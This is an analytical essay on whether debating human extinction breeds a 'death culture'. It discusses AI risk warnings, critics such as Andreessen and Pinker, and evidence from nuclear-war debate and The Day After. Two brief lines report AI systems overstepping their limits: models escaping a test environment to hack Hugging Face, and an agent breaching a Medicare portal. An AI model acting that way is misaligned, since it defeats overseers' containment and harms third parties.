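# Does debating human extinction foster a "death culture"? The objection, the reply that it is education, and the evidence

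## What is extinction debate, and what does the charge of a "death culture" claim?

Extinction debate is the public, academic and policy discussion of how humanity might end, how likely that is and what to do about it. It covers nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and asteroid impacts, and since 2023 much of it has been about artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics charge that it breeds a "death culture", meaning that constant talk of everyone dying makes mass death seem normal, inevitable or even attractive. Defenders reply that the debate is educational. They argue that studying extinction risks, and the assumptions behind the estimates, gives citizens and governments knowledge and judgement they need, because they will make decisions about dangerous technologies whether or not they have studied the subject.

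### Extinction, collapse and other permanent losses

Most of the debate uses the term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in a 2002 paper and refined the definition in 2013. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) found that his wording and close variants were still the most popular.

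ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. In an unrecoverable collapse, by contrast, people survive but civilisation never recovers. Humanity might also suffer a permanent loss while keeping its numbers and technology, if it became stuck forever under a worldwide tyranny. "Global catastrophe" is a looser term, with proposed thresholds ranging from 10 million deaths to a tenth of the world's population, and humanity could recover from many disasters on that scale.

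Nuclear war shows why it is useful to distinguish extinction from catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, as smoke blocked the sun and harvests failed. Another team predicted less soot and milder effects. Even under the first estimate, a great many people could survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Warning of nuclear extinction is therefore a much stronger claim than warning of nuclear catastrophe, and we may not learn much about how audiences react to one warning by studying how they react to the other.

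The broadest part of Bostrom's definition causes more trouble. His 2013 paper lists four ways for things to go permanently wrong: humanity dies out before reaching "technological maturity", never reaches it, reaches it in an irredeemably flawed form, or reaches it and then comes to ruin. Stagnation counts as never reaching it. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, without major technical progress, in the same category as near-term nuclear extinction. They doubt that most people would see the two as morally equivalent, and they want researchers to study how everyone might die separately from which futures are worth having. That separation also helps with the death culture charge, since worrying about slow technological progress can hardly make mass death look normal.

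### Who conducts the debate

The academic part of the debate is small. Cremer and Kemp, then at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, describe a field that had grown over two decades with hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic money, much of it from technology billionaires. The subject has since turned up in less expected places, including a medical ethics journal, where Kellis and Torres's *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (2025) asks clinicians whether a catastrophe that ends humanity differs ethically from one that does not.

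Campaigners and politicians have done more to make the debate public. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, traces some of the steps. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke to the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI". A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Some leaders of AI companies also warn about the technology they are building.

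Several of those leaders signed the debate's best-known text, a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes it in full. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. It gives no probability, date or mechanism. Its aim is prevention, so nobody could fairly read the statement as welcoming extinction. But it lists the end of humanity with problems that health and defence ministries already handle. A critic may object that this treats an unthinkable event as a routine policy matter, and a defender will probably reply that governments prevent disasters by putting them on the agenda.

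### "Death culture", "death cult" and "culture of death"

"Death culture" has no settled meaning, and its use against extinction debate has no traceable origin. The phrase is missing even from exchanges where one would expect it. In 2024 the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça imagined an Earth that was becoming uninhabitable for humans, and proposed that people might build robots to preserve what is valuable in human life. Their proposal invites the charge as much as any academic proposal does. Lavazza (2024) makes a version of the education argument in *Human Extinction and AI*, saying that reflecting on extinction also helps people find solutions to problems they face today.

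Their critics objected in other terms. Alexandre Erler thought they accepted the prospect of extinction too quickly. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, denied this and compared the robots to an insurance policy in case prevention fails. Walter Glannon asked whether value could come from such successors, and Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, mostly addressed that question. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the field, linked their article to "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, rejects that label and denies that the article favours extinction, because its scenario begins with a catastrophe that nobody can stop. Erler's objection is about as near as these exchanges come to the charge of a "death culture", but it is narrower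 and easier to answer.

"Death cult" is an insult that accuses a group of people of wanting or worshipping death. Occasionally it is almost literally true. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that carried out nerve agent attacks, aimed to wipe out everyone except its own several thousand members. People who warn about extinction want the opposite, and they attract a milder insult, "doomsday cult". Issues & Insights' editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) mocked Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, for posting that AI developers believe their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It compares Coxon to Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in 1970, and complains about false alarms. Even if that complaint is fair, a failed forecast does not show that anyone has grown comfortable with mass death.

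"Culture of death" is a term from Catholic teaching. Pope John Paul II used it in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), an encyclical (a formal papal letter on doctrine), chiefly about abortion and euthanasia. He meant a social climate, supported by laws, that treats some lives as disposable, and he was not discussing academic research on how humanity might die out. News coverage of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), featured different wording. According to the news account *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love in the digital world*, Leo condemned a "culture of power" that was "normalizing" war and growing arsenals. He also called it "truly irresponsible" to encourage resignation by pretending that war is inevitable. Critics of extinction debate share his worry about normalisation, the process by which something once shocking comes to seem ordinary, but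 Leo was criticising militarism and the people who excuse it.

### Four claims inside the charge

The "death culture" charge is hard to test as a slogan, but it can be broken into at least four testable claims about what the debate does to people. Any of them could be true while the rest are false.

The claim closest to the words "death culture" is that debate makes extinction more acceptable. Researchers could test this fairly directly by randomly assigning people to read about extinction or something else, then asking them how bad the end of humanity would be and how much they would give up to prevent it. The claim would gain support if the extinction readers judged it less bad and still did so weeks later, and lose support if they judged it equally bad or worse. A higher estimate of the *probability* of extinction wouldn't be evidence either way, since people can think extinction is likely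 and still hate the prospect.

The wording of survey questions matters too, because "extinction" can mean both the dying and the absence of people afterwards. Vilaça quotes Torres's view that nearly everyone would call the mass murder of all humans extremely bad, including most pro-extinctionists, who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. If a survey asked only one question about extinction, we couldn't tell which meaning people were responding to. Authors' own denials don't settle much either, because Lavazza and Vilaça can report what they meant, but the claim is about what readers take away.

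Critics also say that the debate produces despair, and specifically fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. Fear alone is poor evidence of fatalism, because frightened people often act. Better evidence would be that, after a warning, more people agree that effort is pointless and fewer donate, campaign, vote on the issue or go to work on it. If worry and effort rose together, that would count against the claim. In his remark about war, Leo objected to people who present it as inevitable, which is different from objecting to people who describe its dangers. Similarly, telling people they are doomed might have the opposite effect from giving them odds and options, and an average over both could hide that.

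A more common complaint in the AI debate is that extinction talk draws concern away from present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Bareis and colleagues report similar criticism from scholars who would rather direct attention and money to the power of large technology companies or to AI-supported policing of vulnerable groups. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, explain how this diversion could happen using the psychologist Elke Weber's finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that concern about one threat leaves less for others. They argue that a rogue AI like Skynet, the machine villain of the *Terminator*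 films, is vivid enough to take up concern that climate change needs.

This charge combines two claims. The first is that discussing extinction makes people care less about present harms, which can be tested by checking whether people who have just read about extinction care less about job losses, surveillance or the climate than people who have not. The second is that it diverts money or legislative time from present harms to speculative ones. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the resources moved and that they would not have moved otherwise. If concern rose for present harms as well as extinction, that would count against the first claim, and new money that displaced nothing would count against the second. Even if both claims held up, it would not follow that people should stop discussing extinction. Vilaça, who co-wrote the warning about charismatic threats, objects to how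 people divide their worry, but he also insists that thinking about threats to human survival is "crucial today".

The most serious accusation is that debating extinction makes catastrophe more likely. Cremer and Kemp argue that studying existential risk could backfire by feeding other sources of catastrophic risk, and that the field's dominant approach recommends dangerous countermeasures and lends itself to misuse by security-minded governments. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay sceptical of the danger from superintelligent AI, grants that discussing this danger draws the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety, but says it may backfire because the issue is so emotive. Records of actual decisions would support the accusation, such as a government seizing emergency powers because of a warning, or a company racing to build a dangerous system because it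 feared a rival would build it first. Evidence on the other side would show people holding back because someone had warned them. In 2024, for instance, a group of biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life, and which could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The warning will have made the world safer if laboratories drop the work because of it, but more dangerous if it gives someone the idea of making the bacteria.

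Nobody can run that experiment on a whole civilisation, so the evidence on whether warnings backfire has to come from history and will be weaker than survey evidence. The backfire claim is also in tension with the claim about despair, because fatalists do too little, whereas the people in most of these backfire stories do too much. A burst of activity after a warning would count against the despair claim but would not settle whether the warning backfired.

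## Who says today's extinction debate works against life, and why?

Debate about extinction from AI reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On X he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He feared that companies would build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, before they understood it. His post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called 10% "not unreasonable".

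Other researchers had already said much the same to far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. By September the public was more willing to listen. Polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, and in July OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

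Hostile replies came quickly and objected to different things. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the alarm a "doom loop". Other critics doubted that the warning was sincere. Ough (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* that Elon Musk called it a "psy op" and that the researcher Parker Thayer saw it as a well-funded publicity campaign for regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour thought such warnings advertise the product. That suspicion fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before he would have gained any equity in Anthropic.

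Some critics said the fear itself does damage. In *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (Reason, 2026), Matthew Petti blamed that fear for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), written after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman complained that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making ordinary dangers worse.

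None of these people accused Coxon of making mass death attractive. The complaint closest to the death culture charge was about anxiety. Forlini (2026) made it most carefully, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. She assumes that a public warning does good when people can act on it. Coxon named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign, and he published no documents. She concludes that he was more likely to create anxiety than change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz went further and predicted that the fear would produce "terrible policy".

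The best reply is that Coxon did ask for something, though mostly from other AI researchers. He urged them to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without understanding its mind, and to use the moment to demand different conditions. Forlini grants that his example might make it easier for colleagues to speak. Politicians also reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. These reactions are only weak evidence that the warning changed anything, because Sanders and others were already working on AI legislation.

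Forlini's demand for specifics still seems right to me for warnings to the general public, and people outside the labs have offered specifics. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the security researcher Artem Dinaburg suggests starting with better security practices, since the incidents so far have mostly been security failures. He admits that alignment looks much harder.

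### Andreessen and the cost of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a more sweeping accusation three years earlier. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" that is "against technology and against life". It says the campaign's names include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management", a list quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. The list is so broad that it is hard to know what evidence would show that any one of these ideas had demoralised anybody.

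His claim about AI is more precise. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that a missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Read together with the list, this gives an argument against extinction debate:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. If its development slows, some people will die before the help arrives.
3. Talk of existential risk persuades people to slow it.
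4. So talk of existential risk costs lives.

404 Media replies that technology is a tool that people can use well or badly, that the public should have a say in how it is used, and that Andreessen profits if markets alone decide. These are reasonable points about who should decide, but they don't refute the argument about delay.

A better reply accepts that people would die because of a delay in AI, and compares those deaths with the deaths extinction would cause. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the break-even point drops to 0.07 points. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will probably think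 a well-used year could reduce the risk by that much, even without counting future generations.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have two good answers. The risk may be far smaller than Hubinger thinks, or the delay may not reduce it, perhaps because a rival carries on or nobody uses the extra time for safety work. In either case, people would die during the delay without any benefit. But both answers are judgements about extinction risk, and Andreessen can't defend them without the kind of study he lists as an enemy. 404 Media also notes that some accelerationists see rapid development as the only way to save humanity, so they too appeal to human survival.

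### Steven Pinker in 2018 and 2026

The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closer to describing the debate's effect on its audience. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that sowing fear can itself be dangerous, partly because it encourages fatalism, which he summed up as "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" In his view, people who believe that everything will soon end have little reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. Warnings spread that belief, so they weaken the efforts that might prevent disaster.

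His evidence included a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the world's future is grim and that people should therefore concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. I don't think this shows much, because the statement combines a gloomy forecast, which these respondents had already accepted, with a decision about what to do. People can also look after their families and still vote or campaign. And the survey doesn't show whether warnings made anybody gloomy or whether gloomy people find warnings more believable.

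*A detailed critique of one section*, a rebuttal of part of the book, denies that specialists ignore the psychological effects of their work. It points to its writer's own book, which stresses how valuable humanity's future could be and endorses "conditional optimism", the view that things can go well if people make the effort. This example shows that a person can warn about extinction and offer hope at the same time, but not that most warnings do or that readers remember the hopeful part.

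Pinker returned to the subject in 2026 after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI, with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. According to the letter's subtitle, AI's dangers are real, but "doomerism may be counterproductive". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

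In November, Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a different objection, that the forecasts are hard to believe. He quotes "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI seems friendly, cures most diseases and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker sets this beside Alexander's own estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also finds that both men consider AI dangerous and want regulation without a ban, so they may be closer than their tone suggests.

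I take the phrase about moods to mean that a probability deserves weight only if some method produced it, and that these numbers mostly reflect how people feel. That is partly right. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes the related point that "10%" inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the company's next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But governments have to make decisions about new technologies even without good statistics, and refusing to name a number doesn't make the risk zero. Critics can at least dispute a rough estimate if the reasons for it are given.

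The 2018 and 2026 objections would need different evidence, because accurate warnings could still cause fatalism and a poorly founded forecast might not discourage anybody. The objections are strongest together, since nothing offsets the harm of a warning that is baseless and also discourages effort. If the danger is real, some discouragement might be worth accepting for the chance to prevent it.

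### Critics who want death taken more seriously

Schuster and Woods start almost from the opposite end. In *Calamity Theory* they write that they have not found a single specialist in existential risk discussing what "existential" means. For existentialist philosophers the word refers to the situation of someone who knows that they will die and has to make sense of a life that comes with no guaranteed meaning. Martin Heidegger thought that care, for oneself, for other people and for the world, was built into that situation. Schuster and Woods use this background for an argument that goes roughly like this:

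1. People care for one another as mortal, vulnerable beings.
2. Bostrom treats mortality as one of the problems to solve, by turning people into "posthumans" who have escaped it.
3. A field with that ambition loses sight of care, and of concrete suffering from causes such as racism and economic oppression.
4. So societies should respond to catastrophe by improving their practices "of living and dying together" and making decisions collectively, rather than by trying to transcend humanity.

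They cite the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of a catastrophe that people's care for one another, along with new technology, helped make survivable. They also mock a proposal by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu to improve men's behaviour biologically, regarding it as a quick technical fix for a problem that calls for better democracy.

The argument works fairly well against Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as a disaster. It works much less well against the field as a whole. Somebody who wants better pandemic surveillance or fewer nuclear warheads need not want to live forever, and researchers can use a word without following the philosophers who made it famous. Caring about particular people also seems an excellent reason to prevent extinction, because you don't want them killed. Schuster and Woods concede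 that existential thought alone will not stop catastrophes, and call the risk of mass violence with advanced weapons "paramount".

Their history of philosophy also contains some evidence on the death culture charge. In 1843 Søren Kierkegaard imagined human generations passing like leaves in a forest, with an "eternal oblivion" waiting, and turned to religious faith. Thirty years later Friedrich Nietzsche pictured a star cooling until the "clever beasts" living near it had to die, and he went on to affirm individual life and self-creation. Two philosophers are not a representative sample, but both thought hard about extinction and found reasons to live, which shows that the subject has no single effect on the people who dwell on it.

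Pellecchia argued in 2025 that talk of extinction misses what death means to a person. I face my own death as the end of my plans and of my time with people I love, and "a 10% risk" or "8 billion deaths" conveys none of that. A defender can reply that medical statistics leave out the same things, but doctors still use them to save patients whom they also treat as individuals. Extinction also involves a loss that no single death does, because nobody would remain to mourn the dead or continue what they had begun. We need totals to decide what to do, but a debate that dealt only in totals would do little to show why extinction matters.

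These critics would give the public contradictory advice. Andreessen and Pinker think people hear too much about catastrophe, and would presumably like teachers and journalists to discuss it less. Schuster and Woods want more reflection on death, because they think specialists discuss the end of humanity at length while refusing to live with mortality. Evidence that warnings depress people would support Pinker's argument but wouldn't affect Schuster and Woods's.

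### Comparisons with religion and panic

Many critics argue that extinction warnings must be false or harmful because they resemble a religion or a panic. In *The cult of AI armageddon*, Stock (2026) applies this comparison to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. She says that its members think they are uniquely able to prevent future disasters, that their ethics permits an occasional lie for the greater good, and that their money helped build the leading AI companies. She concludes that people should doubt their sincerity.

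Even if Stock is right about the movement, that is only a reason to put less weight on its members' word. People outside it hold the same belief. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question combines extinction with other outcomes, and large numbers of experts can be wrong, but a cult could hardly explain the result.

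Resemblance to a religion is evidence against a warning only if false warnings look religious more often than true ones do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of false warnings of mass death attract prophets, converts and demands for sacrifice, and that 80% of true ones do. If you had given a warning a 10% chance of being true, noticing the resemblance would lower that to about 9%. I expect the real difference between the two rates to be small, because a true warning that everyone might die would also frighten people and attract devoted followers.

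The comparison is more useful as a guide to what to check: whether members of the group punish doubters, whether they admit the error or quietly choose another date when a predicted one passes, and whether their evidence convinces anyone who didn't already belong. The answers could show that a group reasons badly, which is worth knowing even if the group turns out to be right.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has exploited both a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and the public's habit of deferring to technologists. He is right that building a technology doesn't make someone an authority on the end of the world. But we can't tell much about whether a danger is real from the fact that the idea came from fiction. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

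Mueller (2026) makes the best version of the argument from past alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. The paper quotes Wells, who announced shortly after the Second World War that the end of "everything we call life" was near and unavoidable. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller argues that eminent people have predicted the end many times and been wrong, and that AI is simply the latest subject for the same habit.

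This evidence should make people wary of anyone who is certain of doom. One reply is that no correct prediction of extinction could appear on such a list, because nobody would be left to compile it. That doesn't apply to most of Mueller's examples, which concern wars that historians would have survived to record. Some lists also include much smaller claims. The one in Issues & Insights has Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about oil reserves, which is almost no evidence about AI. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to", which presumably requires someone to point out the danger first.

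Mueller's stronger objection to the new warnings is that people who said "10%" can claim they were 90% right if humanity is still here in ten years. This is a real weakness. If a forecaster puts the risk at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, they give survival probabilities of 90% and 99.9%, so a decade of survival favours the sceptic by only about 1.1 to 1. Nobody can learn much from one such forecast, and the people making them ought to add predictions about the next year or two that could prove wrong.

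Panics raise a separate problem because they are partly about how beliefs spread. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 150 million views make him neither more nor less credible than Sharma, who reached about 1 million.

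The headline of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, refers to a disease that killed millions of people, and critics of the response to it mostly objected to what governments did. The comparison is perhaps most useful for showing that a panic can do harm even when the danger is real. Lind argues that AI is many tools with separate uses, and that existing laws, suitably modified, can deal with any threats they pose. This argument would be equally strong without the word "panic". Its weakness is that courts mostly punish companies after the damage, which would be impossible after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

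Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI, though he grants that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings as well. If he is right, there is more reason to check the critics' claims carefully, but Marcus's doubt that AI could realistically kill everyone is no less justified if lobbyists promote it.

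## What happened when nuclear war was debated and taught?

The debate over nuclear war is the longest test of both the charge that discussing extinction fosters a death culture and the reply that it is education. Americans have argued about nuclear war in public since 1945, and by the 1980s psychologists were measuring how films and school lessons about it affected people. Most of the argument was about catastrophe, with extinction as the extreme case.

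### Herman Kahn counts the dead

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued provocatively for discussing nuclear war. RAND was a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) disputed the common belief that all-out war would mean mutual annihilation. He thought it would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe.

Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) includes a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". It estimates that the economy would need one year to recover after 2 million American deaths, ten years after 20 million, and a century after 160 million. Kahn asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that most survivors and their descendants could still lead normal and happy lives.

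Kahn used the table to argue for planning. As a review in The Spectator (1961) explained, people usually assumed that the certainty of retaliation made a deliberate attack very unlikely, but Kahn would not rule out a Soviet one. He argued that if deterrence failed, 20 million deaths would be far better than 160 million, and that shelters, food stocks and war plans might make that difference, so someone had to compare the outcomes in advance.

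James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of *Scientific American*, reviewed Kahn's book in the magazine in 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* quotes him calling it "a moral tract on mass murder". Kahn offered *Scientific American* a reply called "Thinking About the Unthinkable", but its editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned it down, saying he would rather think about how to prevent a nuclear war. Kahn used the title for a 1962 book, where he compared his subject to prostitution in Victorian England. He thought prostitution had lasted so long partly because respectable people couldn't mention it. When critics complained of "icy rationality", he asked whether they would prefer "a warm, human error".

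Kahn was right that refusing to compare 20 million deaths with 160 million saves nobody. But his *On Thermonuclear War* also contains some of the best evidence for Newman's side. Kahn asked Americans how many of their own people they would be willing to lose to retaliate for a Soviet attack on Europe. He reported that after about fifteen minutes of discussion, their answers generally fell between 10 and 60 million, mostly towards the top of that range. The discussion may have made mass death acceptable to them, but this is a weak test because Kahn had no answers from before the conversations and his question assumed that some number was acceptable. Still, it shows how easily people can move from "fewer deaths would be better" to "this many deaths would be acceptable" without hearing any argument for the second.

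### Losing sight of the victims

Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, described how that slide might happen to decent people. In 1984 she attended a two-week workshop that defence analysts ran for 48 college teachers, and then spent a year at their university centre. She liked many of the analysts and found them charming, humorous and concerned, but she was disturbed by how calmly they talked about nuclear war.

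Cohn thought the analysts' vocabulary explained much of their calm. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. "Collateral damage" usually meant dead people. Analysts spoke of "surgically clean" strikes, which would supposedly destroy an opponent's weapons or command centres and little else. Cohn notes that US government estimates of the deaths from such an attack ranged from 2 million to 50 million. She also found the jargon fun to use, and mastering it made her feel in control of weapons that nobody really controls.

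Cohn compares a novelist's account of an atomic bombing, based on survivors' memories, with a general's remarks about a "nuclear environment". In the novel, faceless people scream in black dust, while the general worries about keeping communications working despite "brute force damage to systems". Cohn argues that the experts' language can describe only what a user of the weapons needs to know, so people who speak it stop seeing themselves as possible victims. The more she spoke it, the less nuclear war frightened her. She also saw both hawks and doves enjoy using it.

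Cohn was reporting only her own reactions, and losing her fear didn't make her approve of nuclear war. She later published an attack on the whole way of thinking. Her account is better evidence that specialists can lose their horror of a subject than that they come to welcome it. It is also weak evidence about ordinary people, who never learn the jargon. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, returns to Cohn's argument for what she calls a "new nuclear age", so the worry has continued beyond the Cold War.

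The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that they had quickly stopped feeling anything, although they knew that people were dying all around them. Lifton called the lasting form of this "psychic numbing", a reduced capacity to feel that he thought protects the mind from more death than it can take in. He later extended the idea to people who build nuclear weapons or live under the threat of them.

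A critic of extinction debate could use this idea to argue that hearing about horrors repeatedly might numb an audience. But Lifton, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted people to face what the bombs do, because he thought numbness allowed governments to keep building them.

Günther Anders and Jonathan Schell agreed with him that people imagined the end too little. Anders, a German philosopher, wrote in the 1950s that humans could now make more than they could picture, whereas earlier utopians had the opposite problem. He thought a person could mourn one death, or perhaps ten, but could not feel anything fitting about a million. He urged people to practise being afraid and to frighten their neighbours as well. Schell, an American journalist, argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction would be a second kind of death on top of billions of individual ones, because it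 would also prevent all future generations from being born. He thought people carried on as normal only by refusing to think about this.

### Four decades of opinion surveys

If numbing were widespread, the public would probably look much as Fiske (1986) described it in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. She reviewed more than 50 studies of Americans since 1945. The typical person thought a nuclear war would destroy everything and expected to die in it. On average, respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of such a war in their lifetime at one in three, and those in Chicago at one in two. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it.

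Fiske compares the public to a friend with cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying, who carries on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial. We can't tell from the surveys which description fits the public. A more ordinary explanation for the inaction is that few people do anything political beyond voting, and most didn't expect their efforts to make a difference.

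Her evidence is clearer on whether nuclear war had become more acceptable, and it goes against the critics. The typical American thought the bombing of Japan had been necessary but did not accept any further use of nuclear weapons. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, and that support had held firm over the decades. Younger generations, who had lived with the subject all their lives, were somewhat less willing than older ones to see the weapons used. Kahn's message that people could survive did not catch on either. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. Arsenals had grown enormously by then, which may have changed people's minds more than any debate did. Still, it would be odd for people to become more pessimistic about nuclear war if talk had been making it seem normal.

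The surveys give Anders and Schell some support. People's descriptions of nuclear war contained about twice as much abstract content as concrete detail, and more about ruined buildings than about the dead. Antinuclear activists had much more vivid images of bodies and people screaming. They also believed that citizens could prevent a war, which most people doubted. Survivalists, who stock shelters and food, also rated nuclear war as fairly likely, but they thought it was survivable and couldn't be prevented. Dwelling on the danger therefore seems to push people towards what they already think is worth doing, so vivid images alone may not lead them to campaign against nuclear war.

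### *The Day After*

Anders's remedy was tried on a large scale on 20 November 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million. ABC sent out an eight-page viewers' guide, and Education Week's *Educators Issue 'Parent Advisory' On Post-Nuclear-War TV* (1983) reported that some 2,000 schools had just taken part in a week of programmes on nuclear war. Researchers knew the broadcast date in advance, so they could question people before and after the film.

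Researchers found that it changed how people pictured nuclear war far more than what they wanted governments to do. Fiske reviewed dozens of these studies, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country. Afterwards people expected less food and medical care after an attack, more social chaos and fewer survivors. They thought about nuclear war more often, but only for a few weeks. The studies repeatedly found no effect on their views of arms control or defence spending. Researchers had got much the same result in 1970 with the film *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, which increased anxiety without shifting opinions on policy.

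One national study polled random samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, report that the film did not start a new crusade against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was that President Ronald Reagan gained support, apparently because frightened viewers rallied round him. The film did not turn the country against his arms build-up, as some people had hoped and others had feared.

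These results were plausibly flat because most viewers already thought nuclear war would be terrible and supported a freeze, and the film didn't recommend any policy.

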